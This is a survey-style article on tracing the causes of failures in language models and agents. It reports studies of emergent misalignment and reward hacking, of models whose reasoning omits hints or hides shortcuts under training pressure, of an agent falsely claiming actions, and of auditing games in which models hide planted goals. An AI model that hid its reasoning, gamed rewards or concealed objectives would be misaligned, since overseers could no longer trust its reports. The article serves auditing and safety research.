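Steering also adds the same vector at every token, and this may be a larger change than fine-tuning made. It shows that a feature can control the behaviour, but restoring the feature to its exact strength before fine-tuning would be a closer test of what fine-tuning did.

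Vetter and colleagues repeated the work on four open models. Amplifying one feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. In Gemma 2 and Qwen, however, suppressing the feature that was best at producing misalignment did not reliably remove the misalignment from the fine-tuned models. A feature that is enough to cause a behaviour may therefore not be what caused it in the model under investigation.

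As a control, they also steered three of the models with features picked at random from the 200 that had risen most. The random features produced misaligned answers at most 0.2% of the time on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for features chosen by their labels. A rise in a feature's strength is therefore weak evidence by itself that the feature has a causal role, but the labels did help to find features that had one.

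Wang and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoder on the model as it was before any fine-tuning, which suggests that fine-tuning strengthened persona features already present. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this by extracting persona directions before fine-tuning and testing them against random ones. None of this establishes where the features came from, and OpenAI says only that the personas "presumably" come from varied internet text.

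Vetter and colleagues tested this idea by fine-tuning on the web documents that most activated the features. Fine-tuning on lightly cleaned documents produced few misaligned answers and many incoherent ones. When a language model turned the documents into new questions and answers for fine-tuning, up to 10.4% of Gemma 3's answers were misaligned, compared with 4.0% when it used random documents. The documents' content therefore made a difference, but the experiment tested only its effect during fine-tuning. Showing that such documents created the features would require adding or removing the documents during the first stage of training, which was beyond the study's budget.

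Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their audit was fairly easy. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, could produce it on demand, and had copies of the model from before and after a short period of training.

### Backup parts

Switching off a part may have little effect because other parts compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports this in language models during factual recall, and the names circuit in GPT-2 Small contains backup name movers that copy the name when the main ones are off. Suppose a head adds 2 points to the score of a wrong answer. If an auditor switches it off and a backup supplies 1.5 points, the score falls by only 0.5, so the auditor measures a quarter of what the head contributed in the original run.

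The compensation is usually incomplete. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found it in models of several sizes and families, but removing a head still had a small, noticeable effect. So it helps to record scores as well as answers, as with edits to the input.

When more than one part could produce the result on its own, removing the suspected parts together is a better test than removing them one at a time. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found three features that could each be suppressed without much harm, but suppressing all three at once reduced the model's answers on unrelated tasks to placeholder text.

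### Patches that work by an unintended route

A patch can also make a part seem more important than it is, especially when a program learns what to copy. One such method, distributed alignment search, looks for a direction within an activation that changes the output as desired when patched. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses a tiny network to show how the method can go wrong.

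The network takes a number x and should return it unchanged. It has three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x), and its output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. Only the third unit affects the output, because the first is multiplied by 0 and the second is always 0.

The input 1 gives hidden values (1, 0, 1), and the input 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Patching the first two units from the second run into the first gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1. But a program can instead copy only the direction in which the first two units rise together. This divides the difference of 4 in the first unit equally between the two, which gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2·2 + 1 = 5. That is exactly the output for the input 5, although neither unit had any role in the original answer.

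Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, in an MLP that contributes little to the names task. They measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed:

| Place patched | Whole activation | Learned direction | Learned direction without its disconnected part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP in layer 8 | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Running total after layer 8 | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

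When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the MLP direction that has no connection to the output, most of its effect disappeared. They did the same to the direction in the running total of all the layers' outputs so far, and most of the effect remained. They regard this second direction as a genuine success for the method.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations that people would find intuitive and desirable. They attribute the cases seen in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction between illusory and genuine directions is artificial in the tiny network, where describing the hidden units in different coordinates turns the "illusory"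 direction into the genuine one. They argue that in a real model this change of coordinates would mix the activations of separate components.

Tanyel and Ayvaz offer a check that does not depend on settling this dispute. They prove that the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. In the tiny network, patching the learned direction changes the output by +4, and patching the direction perpendicular to it within the first two units changes it by −4. The sum is 0, which is the effect of patching both units. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect.

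Training can select for such parts. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a direction to make the desired answer as probable as possible, patching it in a small Qwen model's last internal state had three times the effect of patching the whole state. Across 14 models, training the direction to match the effect of patching the whole state removed most of this excess. They recommend reporting the whole-state result next to the result for every learned direction. By that comparison, the direction in the running total also has some excess (140.7% against 123.6%), but far less than the one in the MLP.

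### Finding a fact and editing it

If a model has stored a wrong fact, patching might show where to correct it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. To locate each fact, the researchers added random noise to the subject of the prompt, then restored activations from a run without noise. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, and restoring the right activations partly reversed the drop.

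They then used the editing method ROME to change the weights of one MLP so the model would give a new, false answer. At layer 6, the method's usual target, edits worked slightly less well for facts with a higher recovery there (correlation −0.13). In most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the recovery raised this only to 94.8%.

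ROME worked so well in almost every layer that there was little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tested other kinds of edit, including erasing and strengthening facts, with four editing methods, and the recovery never explained more than another 3.2% of the variation.

A successful repair does not prove that the fault was in the part the auditor edited. An edit in one layer may override information from other layers. Makelov and colleagues propose, more specifically, that an edit can work by activating a pathway the model does not normally use.

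Hase and colleagues argue that patching shows where a model carries information during a run, which need not be where changing the weights would work best. They do not conclude that locating facts is useless. Patching had already shown that MLPs in the early and middle layers help to recall a fact at the last token of its subject, and ROME works better at that token than at others.

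## Can a transcript show where a language model went wrong?

Tracing an error to parts inside a network requires access to its weights. A transcript, the record of a language model's written reasoning, messages and actions during a task, is easier to obtain, and anyone can read it. The actions and tool results are evidence of what happened, but the written reasoning is the model's explanation of why it happened and can be false. The model's reports of its own actions can also be wrong. In *CARE*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) found customer-service conversations in which an agent claimed to have contacted a courier but had not.

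### Planting a hint

Many models now write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. The reasoning is faithful if it mentions the factors that influenced the answer. To test this, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favours a different option. For example, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) randomly selects an option that the model did not pick the first time and adds a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks it is the answer. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

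In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested two models with six types of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Reasoning that left the hint out tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so a detailed chain of thought is not necessarily faithful. When training on rewards made a model rely more on the hints, the model acknowledged them less than 2% of the time.

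Young repeated the test on 12 newer or comparable models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six types of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 of them. In those runs, the rate at which a model's reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. This rate depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. The low figures from 2025 therefore do not apply to every model, but even the best one failed to acknowledge the hint in about a tenth of these cases.

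An auditor who sees only the final answers would miss most acknowledgements of the hint. In a keyword count, these appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the final answers.

These percentages are imprecise because they depend on how the cases are classified. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that exploit a model's tendency to agree with people, agreement between classifiers was as low as 0.06, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifiers have to distinguish acknowledging a hint's influence from merely mentioning the hint. For example, a model can mention a professor's opinion and then ignore it.

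Some switches may also have nothing to do with the hint. Suppose a model switches to the hinted option on 100 questions and mentions the hint in 40 of them. If a neutral sentence of the same length produces the same switch on 20 of these questions, the hint probably caused only about 80 of the switches. If all 40 mentions are among those 80, the model was faithful in 50% of the switches the hint caused, compared with 40% when all 100 switches are counted.

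*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* raises a more basic objection, that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A hint might lead the model to look more closely at option C and find a good argument for it. The written argument could then accurately describe how the model reached C, but not what drew its attention there. The omission still matters to an auditor, because removing the hint would change the answer.

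*Thought Branches* (2025) proposes locating where in the reasoning a hint takes effect by having the model continue its chain of thought many times from different points and measuring how the answers shift. Suppose the model picks C in 10% of runs without the hint. If it picks C in 15% of runs that continue after the third sentence of the hinted reasoning, and in 60% that continue after the fourth, then most of the hint's influence on the answer passes through the fourth sentence, whether or not that sentence mentions a professor.

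### Training that puts pressure on the reasoning

Training can change how often a model mentions its shortcuts without making it take fewer. A shortcut here is a way to earn the reward without doing the task as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common during training, while words associated with them became 61% rarer. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

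An auditor who counted mentions of shortcuts in the transcripts would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as the features did, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, with mentioned shortcuts falling from 89 to 80 and unmentioned ones rising from 11 to 46.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from the training process. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so pressure on the reasoning probably caused the silence about shortcuts in the other run. The comparison involves only two small runs, and the effect could be larger or smaller in a released model.

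Other training choices can also make what a model writes differ from what it does. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that some models learned to take shortcuts while their reasoning described genuine attempts to solve the problem. This happened when training included a KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving far from its original word probabilities, possibly because the original model mostly wrote about solving problems properly and the penalty favoured such text whatever the model was doing.

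A shortcut mentioned in the model's reasoning is a good lead for an auditor. An auditor who finds no such mention has learned little and needs to check the model's actions and finished work.

### Naming the step that went wrong

An agent may take dozens of steps before it fails at a task, and the mistake can come long before anything looks wrong. For example, a search agent might misread a date at step 6 and give a fluent but false answer at step 40. Failure attribution means identifying the step that caused the failure.

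*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark that measures how well language models identify the agent and the step responsible for a failure. It covers failures of 127 systems in which several agents take turns working together. The paper calls a mistake decisive if correcting it and adjusting the later steps would turn the failure into a success. If a run contains several decisive mistakes, the earliest counts as the answer.

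Three experts labelled the 184 failures. They read the logs, checked the websites the agents had visited, and discussed doubtful cases until they all agreed. This took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, and they disagreed on some of these before the discussion. The definition refers to an experiment, but the experts did not correct the step and run the system again, so the labels are based on judgement.

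Zhang and colleagues then had language models search the logs in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading it one step at a time, or repeatedly choosing which half contained the mistake. The best method for naming the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, but the best accuracy for finding the exact step was only 14.2%, and 8.77% on logs from a hand-designed system. Reasoning models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, were not accurate enough to be useful either.

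### The earliest recoverable step

Zhu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *HPFA*, use a definition that an auditor can test by running the model again. For a failed run T, the root cause is step k, where

k = min { j : some replacement s′ⱼ makes R(T, j, s′ⱼ) succeed }

R stands for a rerun that keeps everything before step j, replaces step j with s′ⱼ, and has the model regenerate all the later steps. The root cause is therefore the earliest step whose replacement can recover the outcome. If correcting either step 4 or step 9 would lead to a right answer, step 4 is the root cause and step 9 is treated as a consequence. The model can make new mistakes after the replacement, whereas Who&When assumes that the later steps will be right.

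The word "can" makes the definition weak, because a language model's output varies from run to run and a rerun may succeed by luck. Suppose a model solves a problem in 30% of attempts. If an auditor changes one harmless word in step 1 and reruns everything after it five times, the chance that at least one rerun succeeds is about 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). Step 1 would then count as the root cause, even if there was nothing wrong with it.

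### Why reruns need a baseline

Suppose an agent fails a task, and an auditor suspects step 4. The auditor corrects that step, reruns the later steps ten times, and gets six successes. Because the original run failed, this looks like strong evidence that step 4 was at fault.

The auditor then keeps the original step 4 and reruns the later steps ten times. Five of these runs succeed. The estimated effect of the replacement is

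6/10 − 5/10 = 10 percentage points

and it rests on a single run. If the replacement had no effect at all, and 11 of the 20 runs were going to succeed anyway, the replaced group would still come out ahead half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement from 50% to 60%, by the usual statistical standard, the auditor would need about 390 reruns of each version.

The baseline also changes the diagnosis. The agent can recover from the original step 4 about half the time, so that step did not make failure inevitable, and something later must have gone wrong. If none of the ten baseline runs had succeeded, six successes after the replacement would have been convincing, because a six-to-none split in favour of the replacement would happen by chance only about once in 185 times.

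The replacement step also needs a control. If the person or program that writes it knows the right answer, the new step may give that answer away, and so could rescue the run from almost any point. To check this, the auditor can add equally helpful text at a step that nobody suspects. If that rescues the run just as well, the help matters more than where it was added. Auditors of image models cover random patches as well as the hospital tag for the same reason.

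### Comparing a failure with a success

Testing every step of a long run takes many reruns. HPFA reduces the number by comparing the failed run with a successful one. It gives the model up to eight attempts at each problem and keeps one success and one failure. A language model divides both runs into small steps, matches the steps that do the same thing, and records which earlier steps each one depends on. Since a step may depend on several others, the result is a hypergraph, a network whose links can join more than two points.

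The program starts from the correct answer and works backwards through the successful run until it reaches a step that both runs share. It then treats any later steps in the failed run that have no match in the successful one as possible causes of the failure. It replaces each of these in turn and reruns the rest. If no rerun succeeds, it moves further back and tries again.

Zhu and colleagues counted how often this led to a successful rerun. They compared HPFA with AgentDebug, which looks for errors from a list of known types, and with AgenTracer, a model trained to identify the faulty step.

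| Task | AgentDebug | AgenTracer | HPFA without the hypergraph | HPFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (MATH500) | 30.9% | 27.3% | 54.9% | 64.6% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 37.6% | 46.2% | 81.4% | 76.9% |
| Programming (KodCode) | 16.8% | 11.5% | 34.8% | 53.4% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 5.8% | 5.0% | 11.9% | 23.0% |

Most of the gain on maths came from having a successful run to compare with. The hypergraph helped most on KodCode, where runs averaged 18.2 steps, and made results slightly worse on school maths, where runs averaged 8.2.

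These figures measure successful repair, which is not quite the same as correct attribution. The model solved every problem at least once in eight attempts, so some reruns would probably have succeeded without any replacement. Luck alone does not explain why HPFA did so much better than the other two methods, but the successful run may have helped it write better replacements as well as find the right step. The definition also requires that no earlier step would have qualified. The search does not establish this, because it starts near the end, moves back and stops at the first replacement that works.

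An auditor often has only the failed run, so Zhu and colleagues used HPFA's results to train a smaller tool that identifies the faulty step from that run alone. With the tool's help, the model Qwen3-8B corrected 19.3% of its failures on MATH500, compared with 11.9% through self-reflection alone. On logic questions unlike anything in the tool's training, the figures were 6.6% and 1.2%.

### Search agents and very long records

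The failed runs in Who&When are short by current standards. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,243 failed runs by eight models that search the web to answer difficult questions. The average run has 73 messages and about 65,000 tokens, and three-quarters of those tokens are in web pages and search results. For each run, the benchmark gives the critical step, one of six types of root cause, and a suggested repair. The most common type, at 27.2%, was mismanaging the candidate answers.

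Liang and colleagues define the critical step as the earliest decision at which the failure "becomes established", so that correcting it would allow a competent search to find the right answer. A language model first suggested where the error might be, and one of four annotators from the research team then checked, corrected or rejected the suggestions. Only one person labelled each run, so the labels cannot be used to measure how often two experts would disagree. The model's suggestions may also have drawn the annotators towards errors that language models find easily, which would inflate the scores of the language models tested later. To allow for ambiguity, the annotators marked a short span of acceptable steps around the critical one.

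SearchAuditor, a tool built by Liang and colleagues, has a language model examine each run in three ways. The model reads the whole run at once, works backwards from parts of the question that the evidence does not support, and works forwards from a plan of what the search needed to do. It then rereads the original messages around each suspected step and chooses a diagnosis. It can choose one supported by a single report over the majority's if that report has better evidence.

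With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, SearchAuditor identified the exact critical step in 44.9% of the runs and an acceptable one in 58.7%. The best of the other methods, using the same model, reached about 39% and 52%. SearchAuditor identified an acceptable step and the right type of cause, and proposed a repair that met all of the experts' criteria, in only 32.3% of the runs. These results are better than the 14.2% in Who&When, but the agents, tasks and labelling all differ, so the gap alone does not measure progress. The benchmark also excludes failures whose cause the annotators could not identify from the transcript, and real audits will include some of those.

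Liang and colleagues also resumed failed runs with SearchAuditor's repairs. On one set of questions, the repairs fixed 17.4% of the failures of the model Kimi-K2.6 and raised its accuracy from 34.0% to 45.1%. Some of these runs might have succeeded on a second attempt without a repair, so the increase alone does not show how much the diagnosis helped.

In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that language models settle too early on a plausible error and leave much of the record unread. After the 2026 intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face, for example, investigators needed repeated passes through more than 70,000 messages and files. Raj and colleagues let a model search the files with tools and give a first diagnosis. They then prompt it three more times to challenge that diagnosis and look for evidence it hasn't examined. As a control, they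 continue from the same first diagnosis but ask the model only to reconsider.

They tested this method, Continual Search, on 50 failed tasks with a median record of 286,000 tokens. People had labelled each one with the type of its first consequential error, which could lie in the model, the software around it, the environment or the program that graded the result. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect result:

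| Model | First diagnosis | After reconsidering | After Continual Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.471 | 0.479 | 0.608 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.356 | 0.569 | 0.569 |

Opus benefited from looking for new evidence but not from merely reconsidering. GPT-5.5 benefited equally from both, which does not fit the argument that new evidence is what matters. The samples are also small. On a benchmark of 33 research tasks, Continual Search raised the number of correctly located errors from three to five for Opus and from six to eight for GPT-5.5.

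On short transcripts, including those from Who&When, the extra turns often made the diagnosis worse. The model had already read nearly everything, and telling it to challenge a correct answer could make it switch to a wrong one. An auditor should therefore ask for another search only when a large part of the transcript is still unread.

### The model, its instructions or its tools

The model may not be to blame for the step where a run goes wrong. An agent that wrongly refuses a refund may be following an outdated procedure or relying on a tool that returned the wrong order. Jiang and colleagues address this problem in CARE, a system for improving a customer-service agent that handles food-delivery complaints in seven regions. The agent receives the company's rules as written procedures in its input. Staff can change these rules at any time, so CARE judges each conversation by the rules in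 force when it took place.

CARE uses a separate, more capable model to decide whether each confirmed failure came from the agent's model, the procedures, the tools or the surrounding software. If the agent's model is at fault, CARE cuts the transcript at the first wrong decision and trains the agent's model on a verified correction. Staff repair the other faults directly. Jiang and colleagues warn that treating every failure as a model error could teach the model to compensate for broken tools.

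Controlled replay is a way to make this decision by experiment. The auditor restores the situation at the start of the failed conversation and runs it again, changing only the model, only the instructions or only the tools. In an invented case, the auditor replays a wrongly refused refund 20 times in each version:

| What the auditor changed | Refund wrongly refused |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 of 20 |
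| Another model | 15 of 20 |
| Corrected procedure | 2 of 20 |
| Corrected tool result | 16 of 20 |

The first row is the baseline. Only correcting the procedure makes a clear difference, which establishes the procedure as a cause. Training the model would therefore be the wrong fix.

Sometimes no single change makes a difference, or the auditor cannot restore the original situation because a log is missing or the order has since changed. The right label is then "unknown". Without that option, auditors are likely to label unexplained failures "model error" by default. CARE likewise keeps inconclusive judgements separate from confirmed failures.

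Over five rounds of training, the share of conversations with confirmed failures fell from 6.42% to 1.97%. The share for GPT-5.4, the model the company wanted to replace, was 4.60%. This is a good result for the overall system, but it does not show how often CARE traced a failure to the right component. The rounds combined new training data, repairs to components and changes to the procedures, and any of these could have contributed to the improvement.

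### When several steps contribute

Who&When, SearchAuditor and HPFA all require a single answer for each failure. This makes scoring simple, but some failures have no single root cause. Suppose an agent has to calculate how densely populated a town is. At step 2 it copies the population from the wrong year, and at step 5 it mistakes square miles for square kilometres. Either mistake alone would make the answer wrong, so the failure is overdetermined. An auditor tries three replacements, rerunning all the later steps that are not themselves replaced:

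| Replaced | Successful reruns |
|---|---|
| Step 2 only | 1 of 10 |
| Step 5 only | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 10 of 10 |

After the first replacement, the agent nearly always repeats its mistake with the units, and after the second, the wrong population remains. One lucky rerun would be enough for step 2 to meet HPFA's definition, but a developer who fixed only that kind of mistake would see little improvement.

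In other runs, the chance of success falls over several steps. An auditor can estimate that chance at each point in the transcript by rerunning the agent from there many times. Suppose the agent succeeds in 80% of reruns from the start, 78% after step 3, 50% after step 4, 48% after step 8 and 5% after step 9. By HPFA's definition, the root cause is step 1, because a rerun from there can succeed. But the chance fell most at steps 4 and 9, by 28 and 43 percentage points. These falls do not prove that the agent made a mistake at those steps. For example, a website could have been down at step 9.

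The choice between steps 4 and 9 depends on what the developer intends to do. Step 9 did more harm in this run, but the agent might not have reached that situation if step 4 had gone better, and mistakes like the one at step 4 may be far more common across other tasks. A list of the steps with their measured effects keeps this information, which a single label would discard. Making the list with 100 reruns from each of 40 steps takes 4,000 partial runs, so an auditor would normally use a language model's guesses to choose a few steps and rerun only from those.

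## How often do auditors find a cause that was planted in a language model?

When a real system fails, nobody has the right answer to check an auditor's diagnosis against. Researchers therefore plant the fault themselves, as they did with tags and backgrounds in image classifiers. For language models, they usually run a blind auditing test, in which a red team trains a hidden behaviour or goal into a model and a blue team investigates the model without knowing what the red team did.

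An auditor can succeed at such a test by describing the model's behaviour or by finding its cause. If a model keeps adding chocolate to savoury recipes, an auditor who reports this has described the behaviour. To name the cause, the auditor must also work out what in training produced it, such as training documents that said the model's graders like chocolate. Many published success rates measure only whether auditors described the behaviour, so they are a poor guide to how often auditors find causes.

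### A model trained to please its grader

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a test that graded auditors on whether they found the cause. The red team invented 52 biases for reward models, which imitate human judgement and score a chatbot's answers during training. One such bias was giving high scores to any recipe with chocolate in it. The team trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on synthetic documents that presented the biases as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them in its answers.

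The model went on to exploit reward-model biases that had only been described in its training text. The only link between the 52 habits is that reward models are supposed to score them highly, so Anthropic concludes that the model had learned a general goal of doing whatever it believes reward models favour. The model disclosed this goal readily at first, so the red team trained it never to reveal it.

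Four teams investigated the model, and three of them had a sample of its training data. After a period of open-ended work, Anthropic showed them one of the 52 habits and asked them to find its root cause and other habits with the same cause. A correct answer had to attribute the habits to systematic errors in reward models and identify the 52 biases.

Three teams succeeded, and the team without training data failed. The key step was finding the small part of the data that discussed the biases. After that, a team could read the list of biases or ask the model for it. The fastest team found this data after 90 minutes of work by one researcher. Because there were only four teams, the result is weak evidence that access to the data made the difference. If exactly one team was going to fail for unrelated reasons, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without data. Anthropic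 advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance.

The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's activations into features. It gave the model prompts about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features until it found one for reward model bias. But Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data for text similar in meaning to the prompts worked just as well. The prompts and the planted documents were easy to match because both were about unwanted AI behaviour.

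The sparse autoencoder had an advantage when the auditor started from the symptom. Searching the data for text similar to a chocolate omelette recipe returns more recipes, whereas the features active while the model writes that recipe include some about reward model bias. The researchers switched these features on and off and confirmed that this affected whether the model added chocolate, which establishes a cause inside the network. The link from the features back to the training documents was secure because the red team had written the documents. In a real audit, establishing that link would require retraining the model without those documents.

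### Agents that can repeat the test

People can't retake the test once they know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* replaced the human teams with a language model that could chat with the model containing the planted cause, search its training data and inspect its features. A single agent found the right answer in 13% of attempts. A common problem was that it stuck to an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

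Pooling gives the auditor more attempts, but someone still has to recognise the right answer. If ten agents each had an independent 13% chance of finding the cause, at least one would find it 75% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰), though as many as nine of the ten reports could still be wrong. Anthropic developed and tested the agent on the same planted model, so both percentages may be too high for an unfamiliar model.

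### A report that was 95% confident

In a transcript that Anthropic published, an agent got close to the cause and then moved away from it. Early on, the agent noticed that the model kept recommending bottled water, and at turn 30 it suspected a commercial bias. At turn 126, it searched the training data and found references to a made-up Oxford study of reward models. By turn 132, it attributed the model's habits to fictional research documents. This was nearly right, because the agent had found where the model learned about the biases, but it had not found that the model was exploiting them to score well.

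The agent continued for almost 650 more turns. It noticed similar habits in conversations about beekeeping, sewing and coin collecting, and decided that research on reward models could not explain them. In its final report, the agent listed 139 behaviours and blamed them, with 95% confidence, on "extensive, coordinated fabricated content" covering virtually all areas of human knowledge.

The agent overlooked the possibility that a habit had spread to topics the false documents didn't cover. A model that has learned to put atomic numbers after the names of elements can do so in an answer about beekeeping, even if it has read no false documents about bees. The agent also found that a system prompt could suppress every behaviour, and took this as confirmation that the behaviours came from the training content. But instructions can suppress many habits, whatever their origin. Some items on the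 list, such as giving several examples when one would do, are common in ordinary chatbots. Asking the same questions of the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku from before the planted training would have helped to separate these from the planted habits.

The report lists the fictional research as one source of fabricated content. But a developer who relied on the report might have searched the whole training set for deliberate poisoning, when the documents that mattered were about reward models.

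### Finding the cause without the training data

Outside auditors seldom get the training data, which was crucial in the earlier tests. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a way to audit models without it. The tool uses two language models, one that describes an activation in words and another that tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction.

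The researchers trained the tool on general text that did not include the planted documents, and gave it to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the descriptions of the model's activations, and found some in which the habit was described as a known reward model bias. Agents with this tool could name the root cause without seeing any training data. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text did not reliably help, because it had features for individual biases but none for reward model bias in general.

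The tool mainly helped agents connect an odd habit they had already seen with its cause. It did not significantly increase the number of odd habits they found.

The tool may do less well on an unfamiliar fault. Its descriptions often include false details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend relying on themes that recur across several tokens. They trained the tool on a layer where earlier research had located a feature for reward model bias. Descriptions from versions trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but never reward models. An auditor who didn't already know the cause would not know which layer to choose. The success rates are not comparable with the 13% and 42% from 2025, because the researchers used a different agent and broadened the grading rule to accept evidence from inside the model.

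Agents that could search only the text from the first stage of training, which contained the planted documents, sometimes did better than agents that could search the data from every stage. The agents with all the data mostly searched the later stages, where they expected to find the fault.

### Fourteen behaviours in 56 models

A tool that works on one planted model may fail on others. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. Some, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in particular settings. For example, one model praises everything that Anthropic's researchers show it but responds normally to other people, and another favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

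Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways. They fine-tuned some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had shown it. They then trained the models not to confess, either with only examples of answers that revealed nothing or with a method called KTO, which also penalised confessions. Each combination of behaviour, planting method and concealment method gave one model, for 56 in total. Before the concealment training, models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on conversations to about 9%. After KTO, the rates were about 2% and 1%.

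An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then audited every model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The success rate measures how often the agent described the behaviour, not whether it found the cause in training. Wrong guesses carried no penalty, but in a real audit each one could send developers looking for a fault that does not exist.

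The agent could always chat with the model. Three of the extra tools make the model write something other than a normal reply. Text completion has it continue raw text, user sampling has it write the user's next message, and prefilling supplies the first words of its answer. The agent could use these tools directly or have a second language model write many varied prompts for them.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that identified the behaviour |
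|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, used directly | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Text completion with varied prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling with varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Conversations collected by Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With varied prompts, text completion succeeded in more than 80% of audits of the models trained on documents, probably because continuing a text resembles their training. On models trained on conversations and then with KTO, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The average success rate across tools was 22.2% for these models, compared with 51.3% for the group that was easiest to audit.

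### Good evidence that the agent did not use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested tools without the agent by checking whether each tool's output contained enough information to identify the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this check often failed to help the agent.

One reason is that the agent neglected some tools. It never used text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Other tools distracted the agent. Steering models towards honesty often produced false confessions of misbehaviour, which the agent then investigated. Agents that read Petri's summaries put about a third as many questions of their own to the model as agents without the summaries.

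The agent also misread good evidence. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the answers needed to pass the tests. The sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, which were a useful clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Another model became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

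Internal evidence did sometimes help. In one model that had learned to be sceptical of AI regulation, ordinary chat revealed the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. Adding the sparse autoencoder raised this to 8, but text completion or prefilling with varied prompts raised it to 15. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the way a tool is presented to matter less as agents improve, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is no longer a strong model.

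An auditor's starting knowledge also affects the score. *Distill to Detect* (2026) used the same kind of agent to look for planted preferences. It told the agent to look for a bias in favour of something, without saying what, and counted a run as a success only if the agent named the exact preference, such as one for owls. A real auditor might not know that the fault was a preference.

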